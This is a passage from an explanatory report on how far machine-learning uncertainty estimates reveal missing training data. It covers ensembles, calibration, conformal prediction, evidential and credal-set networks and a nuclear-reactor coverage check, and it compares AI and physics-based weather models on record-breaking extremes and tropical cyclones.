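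They addressed this by selecting examples for which the model was uncertain and predicted an unusual outcome. This improved accuracy with a fraction of the data, in one case about one example in 20. The rule favours rare examples that a noise filter would tend to discard, but it was safe here because the correct answers came from a simulation. With human labels, the same rule could also select mislabelled examples.

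## Whether a model's uncertainty estimate reveals the gap

Pickering and Sapsis chose new examples partly by the model's own uncertainty, which works only if the estimate is high where the model lacks knowledge. Systems that slow down, stop or ask for help when a model is uncertain depend on this too. Some estimates rise where data are scarce, but nobody can rely on this without making assumptions about the region the data don't cover, and the usual tests would not reveal a failure.

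### A robot's estimate in a thinly covered region

In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) had a robot arm learn by trial and error to plug a USB connector into a slot. A second network, the safety critic, estimated the risk that each proposed movement would lead to a violation, such as excessive force or entry into a forbidden area of the motherboard. The critic also estimated its own epistemic uncertainty. When either value exceeded a threshold, a separate recovery policy moved the arm to a safer position.

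One experiment tested whether the uncertainty estimate followed coverage, using 200 recorded attempts from one region where insertions fail. Critics were trained on 10%, 50% and 100% of these attempts and tested on the same 50 held-out attempts. Estimated uncertainty fell with each increase in training data. Using thresholds on both risk and uncertainty, instead of risk alone, cut unsafe events in a three-hour training session from 32 to 15 on average and raised the final success rate from 66% to 83%.

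Even the 10% level included 20 attempts, so the critic always had some examples from the region. The experiment therefore shows that the estimate responds to scarce data, but not how it would respond to no data. The critic was also less reliable in unfamiliar conditions. It detected 82% of unsafe attempts in familiar conditions, but 57% when Shithil and Liu added distracting objects and changed the cable layout.

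### Disagreement that disappears with training

Ensemble disagreement, the most common estimate of epistemic uncertainty, can fall to zero while the missing knowledge stays the same. Young proves this for models trained on many simulated problems so that they can make predictions from a new dataset without further training.

In the two-input example with 10% label noise, each simulated problem has a new hidden bit J, and the best prediction at input 1 is always 50%. With enough training, every network in the ensemble learns to predict 50% there, whatever its starting weights, so the networks' disagreement approaches zero even though J remains unknown.

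The theorem assumes that the model family contains this best prediction, that no other prediction does equally well, and that training reaches it from any random start. In an experiment with ensembles of eight small networks, Young found that disagreement fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 nats at the end. The true epistemic uncertainty was 0.368 nats throughout. An ensemble that sampled from the posterior over J would have given this value, because half its members would have predicted 10% and the other half 90%.

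The trained networks did not become overconfident in this example. A prediction of 50% has the maximum total uncertainty for two outcomes, so a user who looked at the total would know not to rely on the prediction. But because the networks agree, all of that uncertainty is aleatoric under the entropy split, and a developer who collected data only where the networks disagreed would have no reason to collect any at input 1.

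### Disagreement set by the starting weights

Young's second theorem covers linear models with more weights than training examples, where many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example has x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and an output of 3. Training moves w₁ to 3 but never changes w₂, because w₂ doesn't affect the prediction for that example. At a new input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the prediction is the random initial value of w₂.

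An ensemble of such models therefore disagrees by whatever amount the developer built into the starting weights. If these had a standard deviation of 0.1, the predictions at the new input also have a standard deviation of 0.1. If it was 10, so is theirs. In general, let a be the standard deviation of the starting weights, τ the standard deviation of the true weights under the prior, and x⊥ the part of the input x that lies in directions absent from the training data. Then

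$$\text{ensemble variance} = a^2\lVert x_\perp\rVert^2 \qquad\qquad \text{true posterior variance} = \tau^2\lVert x_\perp\rVert^2$$

The ensemble's estimate is wrong by a factor of (a/τ)², which can be very large or very small. Young checked the formula with 256 models, each with 60 weights and 20 training examples. As the scale of the starting weights varied by a factor of about 300, the measured variance matched the formula with a median error of 1.9%. The variance matched the true uncertainty only when a equaled τ.

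Both variances are proportional to ‖x⊥‖², so under this prior the ensemble's disagreement ranks inputs correctly, from the best covered to the worst. A developer could use the disagreement to decide which of two inputs needs data more, but could not use its size to decide whether a prediction is safe. The ranking can be wrong if the prior is not the same in all directions. For this case, the formulas support a milder version of Young's conclusion that disagreement reflects the training procedure and not the missing knowledge.

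### Where ordinary ensembles fall

A typical deep ensemble is closer to the second case, because its members train on one fixed dataset that many settings of the weights could fit. But developers also stop training early, tune the starting weights and use other settings that affect how much the members disagree, so Young places practical ensembles between the two cases. Weight decay, for example, shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. In the two-weight model, it would eventually bring w₂ close to zero in every member, and the members would agree on a prediction for which they had no data.

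Young describes a remedy from earlier work by Osband and colleagues, which draws each ensemble member's starting weights from the prior and keeps the member tied to that draw during training. Under suitable conditions, the members are then samples from the posterior. But the estimate is only as good as the prior, and the data can't correct a wrong prior for weights they don't constrain.

Averaging also reduces disagreement between ensemble members. If each member were the average of 100 independently trained small networks, the variance between members would be one-hundredth of the variance between the small networks, even though no network had learned anything more. A very large network might show this effect if its parts behaved like separate networks whose outputs it averaged. Low disagreement among large models is therefore weak evidence that the models are missing little knowledge.

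*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* found that training randomness outweighed data sampling on CIFAR-10 and three other tasks. The researchers gave the training examples random weights to imitate drawing a new sample, and trained an ensemble on each reweighted dataset. They then separated the differences between datasets from the differences between random starts on the same dataset. For comparison, they also trained an ordinary ensemble on the original data.

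| Task | Training examples | Data-sampling part, relative to training randomness | Ordinary ensemble's estimate, relative to training randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50,000 | 11% | 98% |
| ImageNet photographs | 1.28 million | 30% | 92% |
| Skin lesions | 900 | 66% | 84% |
| News articles | 120,000 | 37% | 88% |

The ordinary ensemble measured training randomness fairly accurately in all four tasks. The paper treats this as support for deep ensembles. It proves that the estimate combining both parts approaches the correct mutual information as the dataset grows, so an ensemble that captures the larger part captures most of that mutual information.

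That proof assumes that the model family contains the truth and that the data can identify the parameters. The paper acknowledges that both assumptions can seem tenuous for deep networks, and the second fails in a region with no data. Reweighting a dataset can't add situations it lacks. If no photograph shows a flooded road, the comparison can't show how much such photographs would have changed the predictions.

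Disagreement can still help find gaps even though training randomness causes most of it. In the two-weight model, all the disagreement came from the random start, and it appeared only where data were missing.

### What held-out data can't test

Developers often check uncertainty estimates by measuring calibration on held-out data. If these data come from the training distribution, they have the same gap as the training set, and even if they include a few rare examples, those would hardly affect the result. Suppose a network makes 9,010 predictions, each with 99% confidence. It is right on 99% of the 9,000 that concern ordinary roads and wrong on all ten that concern flooded roads. Overall, 98.9% are correct, so the network appears well calibrated.

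A model can be perfectly calibrated even in the gap. In Young's noiseless example, a prediction of 50% at input 1 is perfectly calibrated over many draws of J, because the label is 1 in half of them. Adjusting the probabilities would not improve the prediction. Young therefore argues that a model can pass every calibration test even when its estimate of epistemic uncertainty is wrong.

Any quantity computed only from the training distribution has the same problem. Two networks that differ only outside that distribution's support have the same training loss, validation loss and calibration error, so nothing in training favours the more cautious one.

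Ben-Kish, Kumar and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Local Support Learning* while trying to stop language models from losing old skills when they learn new ones. They stored each new skill in an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and added a gate to switch the adapter on only for text like the new training data. The gate can wrongly stay closed on the new data or wrongly open on other text. Training on the new data can correct only the first error, so a gate that is always open would look perfect on those data.

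The team therefore chose a kind of gate that tends to stay closed on unfamiliar inputs. It uses a mixture of bell curves fitted to the new data, each of which falls quickly with distance from its centre. The gate also compares the input with a second mixture, fitted to a small sample of general text. It still opened wrongly on about 16% of the text from other tasks, or 5% when the team smoothed its decisions over neighbouring words. The models kept 96.6% of their earlier performance without smoothing and 98.8% with it.

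This gate controls forgetting rather than estimating uncertainty, but an uncertainty estimate has the same problem. The model's design determines how the estimate behaves where there is no training data. A developer can choose a design that becomes less certain farther from the data, which is often sensible, but the training data can't show whether distance is the right guide to how uncertain the model should be.

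### The guarantee that conformal prediction gives

Conformal prediction can add a guarantee to almost any model. Suppose a network predicts stopping distances. The developer sets aside 999 examples, measures the size of the network's error on each and finds the 900th smallest. An interval that extends this far on either side of a new prediction will contain the true distance at least 90% of the time. The guarantee holds for any network and any true relation, as long as the new case comes from the same process as the 999 examples.

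But the 90% is an average over all cases. If one case in 1,000 involves a flooded road and the intervals for flooded roads are always wrong, the other intervals need to be right only 90.09% of the time to keep the average at 90%.

No method can give a useful guarantee of this kind for every individual input without further assumptions. Some regions are so rare that the dataset almost certainly contains no examples from them. If the true outputs in such a region were different, the dataset would almost certainly be the same, so the method would return the same interval. To keep its guarantee, that interval would have to cover both the original and the changed outputs. The change could be any size, so no finite interval would be long enough.

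A developer can get a separate guarantee for flooded roads by setting aside examples of flooded roads alone. This takes at least nine examples for a 90% guarantee and 99 for a 99% guarantee. With fewer, the procedure can return only an interval that includes every possible distance. This interval does not help in deciding when to brake, but it correctly shows that the data put no limit on the answer.

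A conformal prediction interval widens when the network makes errors through missing knowledge, but only if those errors occur in the examples set aside for calibration. The objection by Manchingal and colleagues that conformal prediction basically models aleatoric uncertainty is therefore only partly fair. However, the method doesn't show how much of the interval's width more data could remove.

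### Evidential networks

Shithil and Liu's critic is an evidential network. Instead of one probability for each class, as an ordinary classifier gives, an evidential classifier gives a distribution over possible probabilities. A wide distribution is meant to indicate missing knowledge. This way of estimating uncertainty is faster than using an ensemble because it takes a single pass through one network.

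Training a network to estimate its own epistemic uncertainty is difficult because the training examples contain outcomes but not the correct amount of uncertainty. Young reports that Bengs and colleagues proved in 2022 that minimising a loss does not push a network to represent epistemic uncertainty faithfully. Manchingal and colleagues cite the same work for the criticism that, with many evidential losses, epistemic uncertainty does not fall as data are added.

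For example, two networks might predict tosses of a fair coin. One is certain that the probability of heads is 50%, and the other spreads its belief evenly from 0% to 100%. If the loss scores each network's averaged prediction, both have a loss of 0.693 nats per toss, so the data favour neither. If the loss instead scores each possible probability separately and averages the scores, the certain network still has a loss of 0.693 nats, but the other has a loss of 1 nat. This second loss favours certainty, however few tosses the network was trained on.

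The critic in Shithil and Liu's robot has a similar ambiguity. It predicts a number (a transformed risk), and its output includes three parameters that control the spread: ν, α and β. The epistemic variance is

$$\frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}$$

but the main part of the loss depends only on the overall distribution of the predicted number. With α = 2, the settings ν = 1, β = 1 and ν = 9, β = 1.8 give exactly the same overall distribution. The first has an epistemic variance of 1 and the second has 0.2. A further term in the loss penalises large ν and α when the prediction is wrong, so it favours the first setting. The size of the epistemic estimate therefore depends on how the designers wrote and weighted that penalty. This is compatible with the estimate falling as coverage rises, as it did in their experiment, but it is a reason not to trust the value itself.

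### Sets of probabilities

Manchingal and colleagues argue that one probability distribution can't fully express ignorance. They propose that a model return a set of distributions, called a credal set. If we know a coin is fair, the set contains only a 50% chance of heads, but if we know nothing about the coin, it contains every probability from 0% to 100%. The set can shrink as we observe more flips.

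Part of their case is that a Bayesian must choose a prior with definite probabilities before seeing any data, and a prior that looks neutral may not be. Suppose all we know about a square is that its sides are at most one metre long. If every length is equally probable, there is a 50% chance that the sides are shorter than half a metre, but if every area is equally probable, the chance is 25%. A set of distributions can include both of these priors.

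A Bayesian can reply that a distribution over the coin's possible biases already separates a coin known to be fair from one whose bias is unknown, as the entropy split does. Manchingal and colleagues accept that priors over priors can model epistemic uncertainty, but say that they require a great deal of computation in large problems. They present sets as a generalisation of Bayesian methods and do not propose abandoning those methods.

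*Epistemic Deep Learning*, Manchingal's doctoral thesis, develops one such model, the random-set neural network. This network can assign belief to a group of classes, such as "cat or dog", without dividing that belief between them. The width of the resulting credal set measures epistemic uncertainty.

In Manchingal and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, set-based models separated familiar from unfamiliar images better than Bayesian networks and ensembles did, and were more accurate and better calibrated. The random-set network's predictions had low entropy on CIFAR-10 photographs and high entropy on photographs of house numbers. They also give two examples from ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs chosen because they mislead classifiers. An ordinary network labelled a pelican as a jeweller's loupe with 86.9% confidence and a pug as a swing with 94.95%. The set-based network also got both wrong,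 but its confidence was 3.96% for the pelican and 32.93% for the pug.

These results show that set-based networks can be more cautious on some unfamiliar images, but not that the sets become wide wherever data are missing. The network learns its sets from the training examples, so two networks could return the same sets on all those examples and very different ones elsewhere. Manchingal and colleagues acknowledge that most of these methods give no statistical guarantee by themselves, and that there is no accepted common measure for comparing them with other methods.

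### A benchmark with known uncertainty

Most tests of epistemic uncertainty check whether it helps with another task, such as spotting unfamiliar images. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) compared estimates with the correct values. They took the inputs from 13 real datasets and generated artificial outputs by drawing a function from a known prior and adding known noise. They then applied Bayes' rule with the same prior to calculate how much uncertainty the training data left at each input.

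Their main target combines this uncertainty with the model's own error. If f̄(x) is the average of the functions that remain plausible and f̂(x) is the model's prediction, then

$$\text{epistemic uncertainty} = \operatorname{Var}\big(f(x)\mid D\big) + \big(\bar f(x) - \hat f(x)\big)^2$$

The first term is large where data are scarce, and the second is large where the model's inference from the available data is poor. The 312 tasks covered three kinds of prior, four patterns of noise and two patterns of data coverage, and the team repeated each task ten times.

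They scored 17 methods by rank correlation, which is 1 if a method ranks all the inputs correctly by uncertainty and 0 if its ranking is unrelated to the correct one. For epistemic uncertainty, the average scores ranged from 0.16 to 0.69, and the evidential network was one of the two worst methods. The methods ranked almost the same under both patterns of coverage. Every method followed the first term of the formula more closely than the total, so they all tended to miss the model's own bias, including error shared by all members of an ensemble.

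The two best methods were a type of Gaussian process and SNGP, which puts an approximate Gaussian process on top of a neural network. Their uncertainty estimates increase as inputs get farther from the data. This can fail in an ordinary network if an unfamiliar input has nearly the same internal features as a training example, because the last layer can't distinguish them. SNGP limits how much each layer can distort distances. Wizgall and colleagues found that SNGP scored 0.65, while a related method without this limit scored 0.38. Adding the limit to four other methods that use a single network's features raised their scores by 0.10 to 0.11, but did not improve ensembles.

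The benchmark covers only numerical predictions from tables of data, and its correct answers depend on the chosen priors. Methods did better when the prior resembled their own assumptions. The scores may therefore not apply to photographs or text.

### Red wine and white wine

Wizgall and colleagues also tested whether the estimates could reveal a kind of input that was entirely missing from training. They trained the models on chemical measurements of white wines, then gave them measurements of red wines and new white wines. The table shows how often a random red wine received a higher uncertainty than a random white one, where guessing would score 0.5.

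| Method | All wines | Wines matched for distance from the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.968 | 0.666 |
| SNGP | 0.976 | 0.547 |
| Best Gaussian process in the main benchmark | 0.979 | 0.534 |
| Evidential network | 0.482 | 0.569 |
| Distance from the training data, without a model | 0.982 | 0.537 |
| Classifier trained on both red and white wines | 0.997 | 0.954 |

Most red wines have measurements far from those of white wines, and nearly all the better methods detected them. The team then selected red and white wines at equal distances from the training data. These red wines still had unusual combinations of measurements, and their correct epistemic uncertainty was higher. The two best methods in the main benchmark now did little better than guessing, and the ensemble did only moderately well. The classifier's score of 0.954 shows that the measurements contained enough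 information to tell the wines apart. But the classifier needed examples of red wine, which a developer with a real gap would not have.

The ranking of the methods also changed, and the ensemble moved from sixth place to first. Wizgall and colleagues conclude that a method that does well on one set of unfamiliar inputs won't necessarily do well on another, and that such tests can't directly measure how good an epistemic estimate is. This weakens the evidence for set-based models, because much of it comes from such tests.

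### Checking coverage in a nuclear reactor

In the first wine test, a simple distance measure outperformed every uncertainty estimate. Developers can therefore check coverage directly by comparing new inputs with the training data, without knowing the correct outputs.

Engineers have tried both approaches on a network that supports the control system of a nuclear reactor. The network estimates the peak temperature at the centre of the fuel, which the operators can't observe, from readings such as coolant flow and pump speed. In *Data Coverage Assessment on Neural Network Based Digital Twins*, Wang, Lin and Dinh (2023) classified a situation as not covered by the training data if the network's own epistemic uncertainty exceeded a threshold. To check these classifications, they counted a situation as truly covered if the network's temperature estimate was accurate.

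A first network was trained on simulated pump failures, with the uncertainty threshold set so that 99% of the training data fell below it. Across three test sets combined, at least 95% of the situations the method classified as covered actually were, and it detected at least 95% of the uncovered ones. The same rule worked less well for a second network, which dealt with more complicated accidents. With one type of ensemble, it classified 978 of 8,129 uncovered situations as covered. These are the dangerous errors, because operators would trust a wrong temperature estimate.

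Wang and colleagues then adjusted both the uncertainty threshold and the definition of an accurate prediction, and the number of dangerous errors fell to 3 out of 5,805. But they made these adjustments using the correct temperatures for the same 14 simulated accidents on which they reported the result, so new accidents might produce more errors. The best uncertainty threshold was also well above any value in the training data, so they would not have found it from the training data alone.

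Earlier work on the same control system compared the data more directly. One team measured the KL divergence between the training and test distributions of the quantity of interest and found that it correlated strongly with the network's error. Another team matched each new accident with the most similar one in the training data, using a method that stretches or compresses time to align two records. Errors were larger when the records were less similar.

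The simplest direct check is whether each reading lies within the range seen in training. Wang and colleagues decided against it because it ignores how the readings relate to one another. For example, a car's training data might include wet roads and temperatures of −10°C but never both together. On a wet road at −10°C, each reading would be in range, but the combination would be new. Labelling whole accidents as covered or uncovered can also mislead. Some severe accidents in the tests began the same way as milder ones in the training data, and the network predicted their early stages accurately.

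Distance measures take combinations into account, but the developer has to decide which differences matter. A photograph of a shallow puddle may be almost identical to one of a deep flood, while two photographs of the same dry road, taken at noon and at night, differ in nearly every pixel. No comparison of inputs can detect a difference that the inputs don't record, so a car with no way to sense ice would match an icy road to the dry roads in its training data.

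## A test from weather forecasting: extremes missing from the training data

Weather forecasting is a good field for testing how models behave outside their training data. The outcome of each forecast is known within days, and researchers can remove a class of event from the training data, retrain the model and test it on real events of that class.

Traditional weather forecasts come from physics-based models, which solve equations for the motion of the atmosphere. AI weather models learn from reconstructions of past weather, usually ERA5, which combines past observations with a physics-based model. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers use about 40 years of data to train a network to predict the global atmosphere's state 6 to 24 hours ahead from its current state. Feeding each prediction back into the network extends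 the forecast to several days.

A record-breaking event is more extreme than anything in the earlier data for its location, so a model trained only on those data has no local example of an event that extreme. Hassanzadeh and colleagues list unprecedented extremes among the known failures of AI weather models, and an experiment with tropical cyclones supports this. However, newer evidence on record-breaking heat and cold favours AI systems that forecast probabilities.

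### Training without the strongest storms

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) used FourCastNet, an AI model that predicts 20 atmospheric variables in six-hour steps. They measured a storm's strength by its lowest sea-level air pressure in hectopascals (hPa), with lower pressure meaning a stronger storm. They prepared five versions of the ERA5 data for 1979–2015.

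| Training set | What the team removed |
|---|---|
| Full | Nothing |
| No strong storms | Every global snapshot with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics (25% of the data) |
| Random removal | The same amount of data, chosen at random from snapshots without strong storms |
| No strong Western Pacific storms | Snapshots with a pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical Western Pacific |
| No strong North Atlantic storms | Snapshots with a pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical North Atlantic |

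The 988 hPa threshold roughly separates Category 3–5 cyclones from weaker ones in ERA5. The team trained 25 networks, five on each dataset, from different random starting weights. They tested the networks on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018–2023, defined as storms whose pressure stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. Each network made 51 forecasts per storm from slightly different initial conditions.

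Hurricane Lee's pressure in ERA5 fell to about 960 hPa in 2023. With models trained on the full data or after random removal, almost all of the 255 forecasts fell below 970 hPa, although they lagged the real storm by about a day. With models trained without strong storms, every forecast showed Lee weakening at first and then strengthening very slowly. None fell below 980 hPa in five days, so even the lowest was about 20 hPa too high.

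The other storms followed the same pattern. When forecasts began a day before a storm reached 988 hPa, the networks trained without strong storms predicted the first day of strengthening fairly well. The predicted strengthening then slowed sharply, and the predicted pressure barely dropped below 980 hPa. When forecasts began a day after a storm had passed 988 hPa, the networks predicted that it would weaken. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

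Removing data at random did almost no harm, so the loss of a quarter of the data can't explain the failure. The failure also didn't show up in the usual measures of accuracy. The networks trained without strong storms matched the others on global weather, tropical weather, Category 1–2 cyclones and the paths of Category 5 cyclones.

Disagreement between the networks would not have revealed the gap either, because all five networks trained without strong storms made the same mistake for Lee, despite their different starting weights. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues write in SIAM News that the model reverts to what it learned and "confidently" predicts mild conditions as a catastrophe approaches.

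### Strong storms in another ocean

The dataset without strong tropical storms still contained many pressures below 988 hPa, because storms outside the tropics often reach them. These examples did not help the model forecast strong tropical storms. Tropical cyclones get their energy from heat released as water vapour condenses, while storms in the middle latitudes get theirs mainly from temperature contrasts in the atmosphere. In the tropics, winds strengthen markedly as pressure falls below 1,000 hPa, but in the middle latitudes very low pressure often comes with light winds.

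Strong tropical storms in another ocean helped much more. The networks trained without strong Western Pacific storms predicted strengthening for every Category 5 storm tested there, and the networks trained without strong North Atlantic storms did the same in the Atlantic. Many of these forecasts had pressures well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, removing that ocean's strong storms from the training data made almost no difference. On average, though, the full dataset gave better forecasts, possibly because it contained more strong storms.

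This transfer surprised Sun and colleagues, because the inputs implicitly reveal where a storm is, and a network could have learned separate rules for each ocean. The networks apparently learned something about strong storms in general, but not a basic physical law that such storms follow. In a real cyclone, above the lowest layer of air, the inward push from the pressure difference approximately balances the outward centrifugal and Coriolis forces. Within about 200 km of the centre, forecasts from the full-data networks violated this balance about as badly as those from the networks trained without strong storms. The full-data networks still predicted intensity much better, so the team concludes that the other networks failed mainly because their training data lacked comparably strong storms.

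The random-removal control makes this a convincing test of cause and effect. However, the test covers only one model and one kind of extreme event, because training a single network took about a week on four high-end processors. Sun and colleagues expect the result to apply to other AI weather models that learn in the same way, but some kinds of extreme event may be easier to learn from weaker examples.

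### Forecasts of record-breaking weather

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested existing models without removing anything from their training data. They divided the world's land, excluding Antarctica, into a grid and found the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind in each cell for each calendar month over 1979–2017. Any later value beyond these limits counted as a record. In 2020, there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. One heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells, so these are not independent events.

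The study compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Over all cases in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times (the time between a forecast and the weather it predicts), and all three AI models predicted wind better. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES was better at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest for forecasts up to a few days ahead. Results for 2018 were similar.

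The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated their intensity. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which an event broke the old record, while HRES's error for cold records stayed nearly constant. Zhang and colleagues say the AI models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme local value in the training data. They attribute the difference to the physical equations in HRES, which apply to record-breaking weather as well as to any other weather.

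### Why good forecasts fall short on selected extremes

The growing error does not prove there is a cap. In *Beyond the record* (2026), Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues point out that even an ideal forecast of the average outcome underpredicts events chosen because they turned out to be extreme. Models trained to minimise squared error learn to forecast this average because it has the smallest expected squared error.

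Suppose the temperature y on a summer afternoon is the sum of a predictable part and an unpredictable part. Both are normally distributed, with standard deviations s and σ. The unpredictable part averages zero, so the best single forecast ŷ is the predictable part. If μ is the average temperature, then among all afternoons that reach a particular temperature y, the average shortfall is

$$\mathbb{E}[y-\hat y \mid y] = \frac{\sigma^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}\,(y-\mu)$$

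With μ = 25°C, s = 4°C and σ = 2°C, the fraction is 0.2. The forecast is on average 2°C too low on days that reach 35°C, 3°C too low at 40°C and 4°C too low at 45°C. The shortfall grows linearly with the temperature reached, as in Zhang and colleagues' results, even though nothing limits the forecasts and no better single forecast exists.

Judging forecasts only on extreme outcomes can also reward exaggeration. Someone who predicts a record every day will never miss one, and the test leaves out the false alarms. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues made two further checks to address it. In the first, they selected only cases in which both HRES and GraphCast had predicted a record. In the second, they counted false alarms as well as misses, and adjusted the forecasts up or down to compare them at different levels of caution. HRES performed better in both checks.

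Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, add that HRES forecasts one physically possible course of the weather, so it keeps peaks that an average smooths away. But this can't fully explain its lower error on records. In the example above, a single realistic run would equal the predictable part plus a random deviation unrelated to the one in the real weather. On days that reach 40°C, both this run and the ideal average would be 3°C too low on average, but the run's typical (root mean square) error would be larger, at 4.0°C compared with 3.5°C.

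HRES must therefore have had some other advantage, such as better information about extremes, a tendency to forecast high temperatures, or a favourable reference for measuring error. Wessel and colleagues found that on heat records, HRES forecast higher temperatures than the average of ECMWF's own physics-based ensemble more than 80% of the time. An ideal single run would be above an ideal ensemble's average only half the time.

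Sun and colleagues trained every version of FourCastNet in the same way and tested them all on the same storms, so selection can't explain the failure in the cyclone experiment.

### Systems that forecast probabilities

Probabilistic systems avoid much of this problem by producing many possible forecasts instead of one average. A good system can assign the right probability to a record even when its average forecast stays below it. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four such AI systems, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast-mini, with IFS-ENS, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. They used weather over land in 2022 and defined records using ERA5 data for 1979–2021.

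They scored every case, whether or not a record occurred. If F(z) is the forecast probability that the value will be at most z, x is the value that occurred and u is the old record, the main score for heat is

$$\int_u^\infty \big[F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{x\le z\}\big]^2\,dz$$

Lower scores are better. A system's score rises if a record occurs and the system gave too little probability to values that high, or if no record occurs and it gave any probability to values above u. The team also raised u beyond the old record in steps scaled to how much the month's extreme varies from year to year at that place. The table shows the range of improvement over IFS-ENS across the four AI systems.

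| | At the old record | Two standard deviations beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Heat, 2 days ahead | 18% to 34% | 55% to 62% |
| Heat, 10 days ahead | 2% to 10% | 26% to 46% |
| Cold, 2 days ahead | 34% to 41% | 20% to 42% |
| Cold, 10 days ahead | 9% to 17% | One system 4% worse, the others better |

The results for wind were weaker. In forecasts two days ahead, three of the systems improved on IFS-ENS by 16% to 19% at the old record, but GenCast-mini, a reduced version of a larger model, was 29% worse. Ten days ahead and two standard deviations beyond the record, WeatherNext 2 and U-Cast were about 5% worse than IFS-ENS. Only ArchesWeatherGen outperformed IFS-ENS at every lead time and threshold.

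Much of the advantage for heat came from fewer false alarms. For forecasts two days ahead, with the old record as the threshold, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement came from cases in which no record occurred. IFS-ENS forecast heat two standard deviations beyond the record about eight times as often as it happened. Only 28 cases of heat went that far, where a case is one grid cell at one time. Avoiding false alarms is useful in a warning system, but it doesn't show that the AI systems can foresee unprecedented heat.

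The evidence for cold is better. Across the 203 cases two standard deviations beyond the old record, all four AI systems scored better than the physics-based ensemble two days ahead. WeatherNext 2's average loss was 0.38°C, about half the ensemble's 0.74°C.

Wessel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about heat with WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, the operational version of GenCast. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of heat records in 2022 were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature exceeded every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, even those made 12 hours ahead, while the AI systems, particularly WeatherGen, had assigned substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one.

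However, the physics-based ensemble's share of missed records fell to 9–16% after a simple statistical correction fitted to earlier forecasts in each grid cell. Many of its misses therefore came from ordinary local errors that past data could correct. The AI systems still gave better probabilities than the corrected ensemble. Three days ahead, their scores for predicting records were 21% and 24% better than the uncorrected ensemble's, while the corrected ensemble's score was 14% better.

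### Which version of the weather counts as true

The ranking also depends on which data researchers use as the truth. ERA5 has a resolution of about 31 km. The main alternative, HRES-fc0, is the starting state of each HRES forecast. Its resolution is about 9 km, so it shows more detail around mountains and coasts. Using the same historical limits for both datasets, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 record-breaking cases for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in HRES-fc0, but only 317,268 appeared in both.

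Zhang and colleagues followed common practice and scored the standard AI models against ERA5 and HRES against HRES-fc0. They also scored versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather used in operational forecasting against HRES-fc0, and HRES still performed better. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid, scoring every model against the same reference, either ERA5 or HRES-fc0. For two-day forecasts of heat and cold records selected from ERA5, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES when ERA5 was the reference, but HRES had the smallest error when HRES-fc0 was the reference. HRES kept its advantage on observed wind records with either reference.

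The probabilistic systems' scores also depend on this choice. With HRES-fc0 as the truth, the three systems trained only on ERA5 generally did worse than IFS-ENS at the old heat record, but usually did better at more extreme thresholds. WeatherNext 2, which had further training on HRES-fc0, did much better on temperature overall. In the study by Wessel and colleagues, the two operational AI systems clearly beat the physics-based ensemble when scored against HRES-fc0, but the results against ERA5 were mixed. Models seem to do better when scored against the reference they were trained on. All these studies also take their historical limits from ERA5, which may put the physics-based models at a further disadvantage.

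Thermometer readings are a more independent check, although both reconstructions use them. Wessel and colleagues compared the forecasts with data from 5,778 weather stations and defined records by each station's own history. WeatherNext 2 improved on the physics-based ensemble's score for heat records by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours, and WeatherGen by 7% and 16%. But about half of the heat records were hotter than every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble.

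### A cyclone's path and its strength

Newer systems also forecast the paths of cyclones well, but not their peak strength. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, evaluated probabilistic AI models on 178 tropical cyclones. Among 41 storms from 2025 with enough usable forecasts, FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, gave better probabilities for the storm's location than IFS-ENS in about 90% of cases. Lowry (2026) reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that Google DeepMind's hurricane model also beat the US National Hurricane Center's official track forecasts in the season up to September 2026.

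FGN and GenCast still tended to underestimate a cyclone's strongest winds at short and intermediate lead times. Further training on HRES-fc0 did not remove this bias. Chalumeau and colleagues suggest that it persists from the original training on ERA5, which also understates these winds. If they are right, training on more years of ERA5 would not correct it.

The difference between path and intensity fits the withholding experiment. Sun and colleagues explain that large-scale winds, which are not rare, largely determine a cyclone's path. Their networks, trained without any strong storms, could therefore predict the path of a Category 5 storm but not its intensity.

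Even average scores calculated near the storms can hide this weakness. In tests on cyclones from 2021–2023, GenCast scored better overall around them than FourCastNet 3, a successor to the model that Sun and colleagues used, but it underestimated peak winds by more. All these AI models had strong cyclones in their training data, so the evaluation shows how well they handle rare events that the data cover, not events missing from the data.

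### Local records with precedents elsewhere

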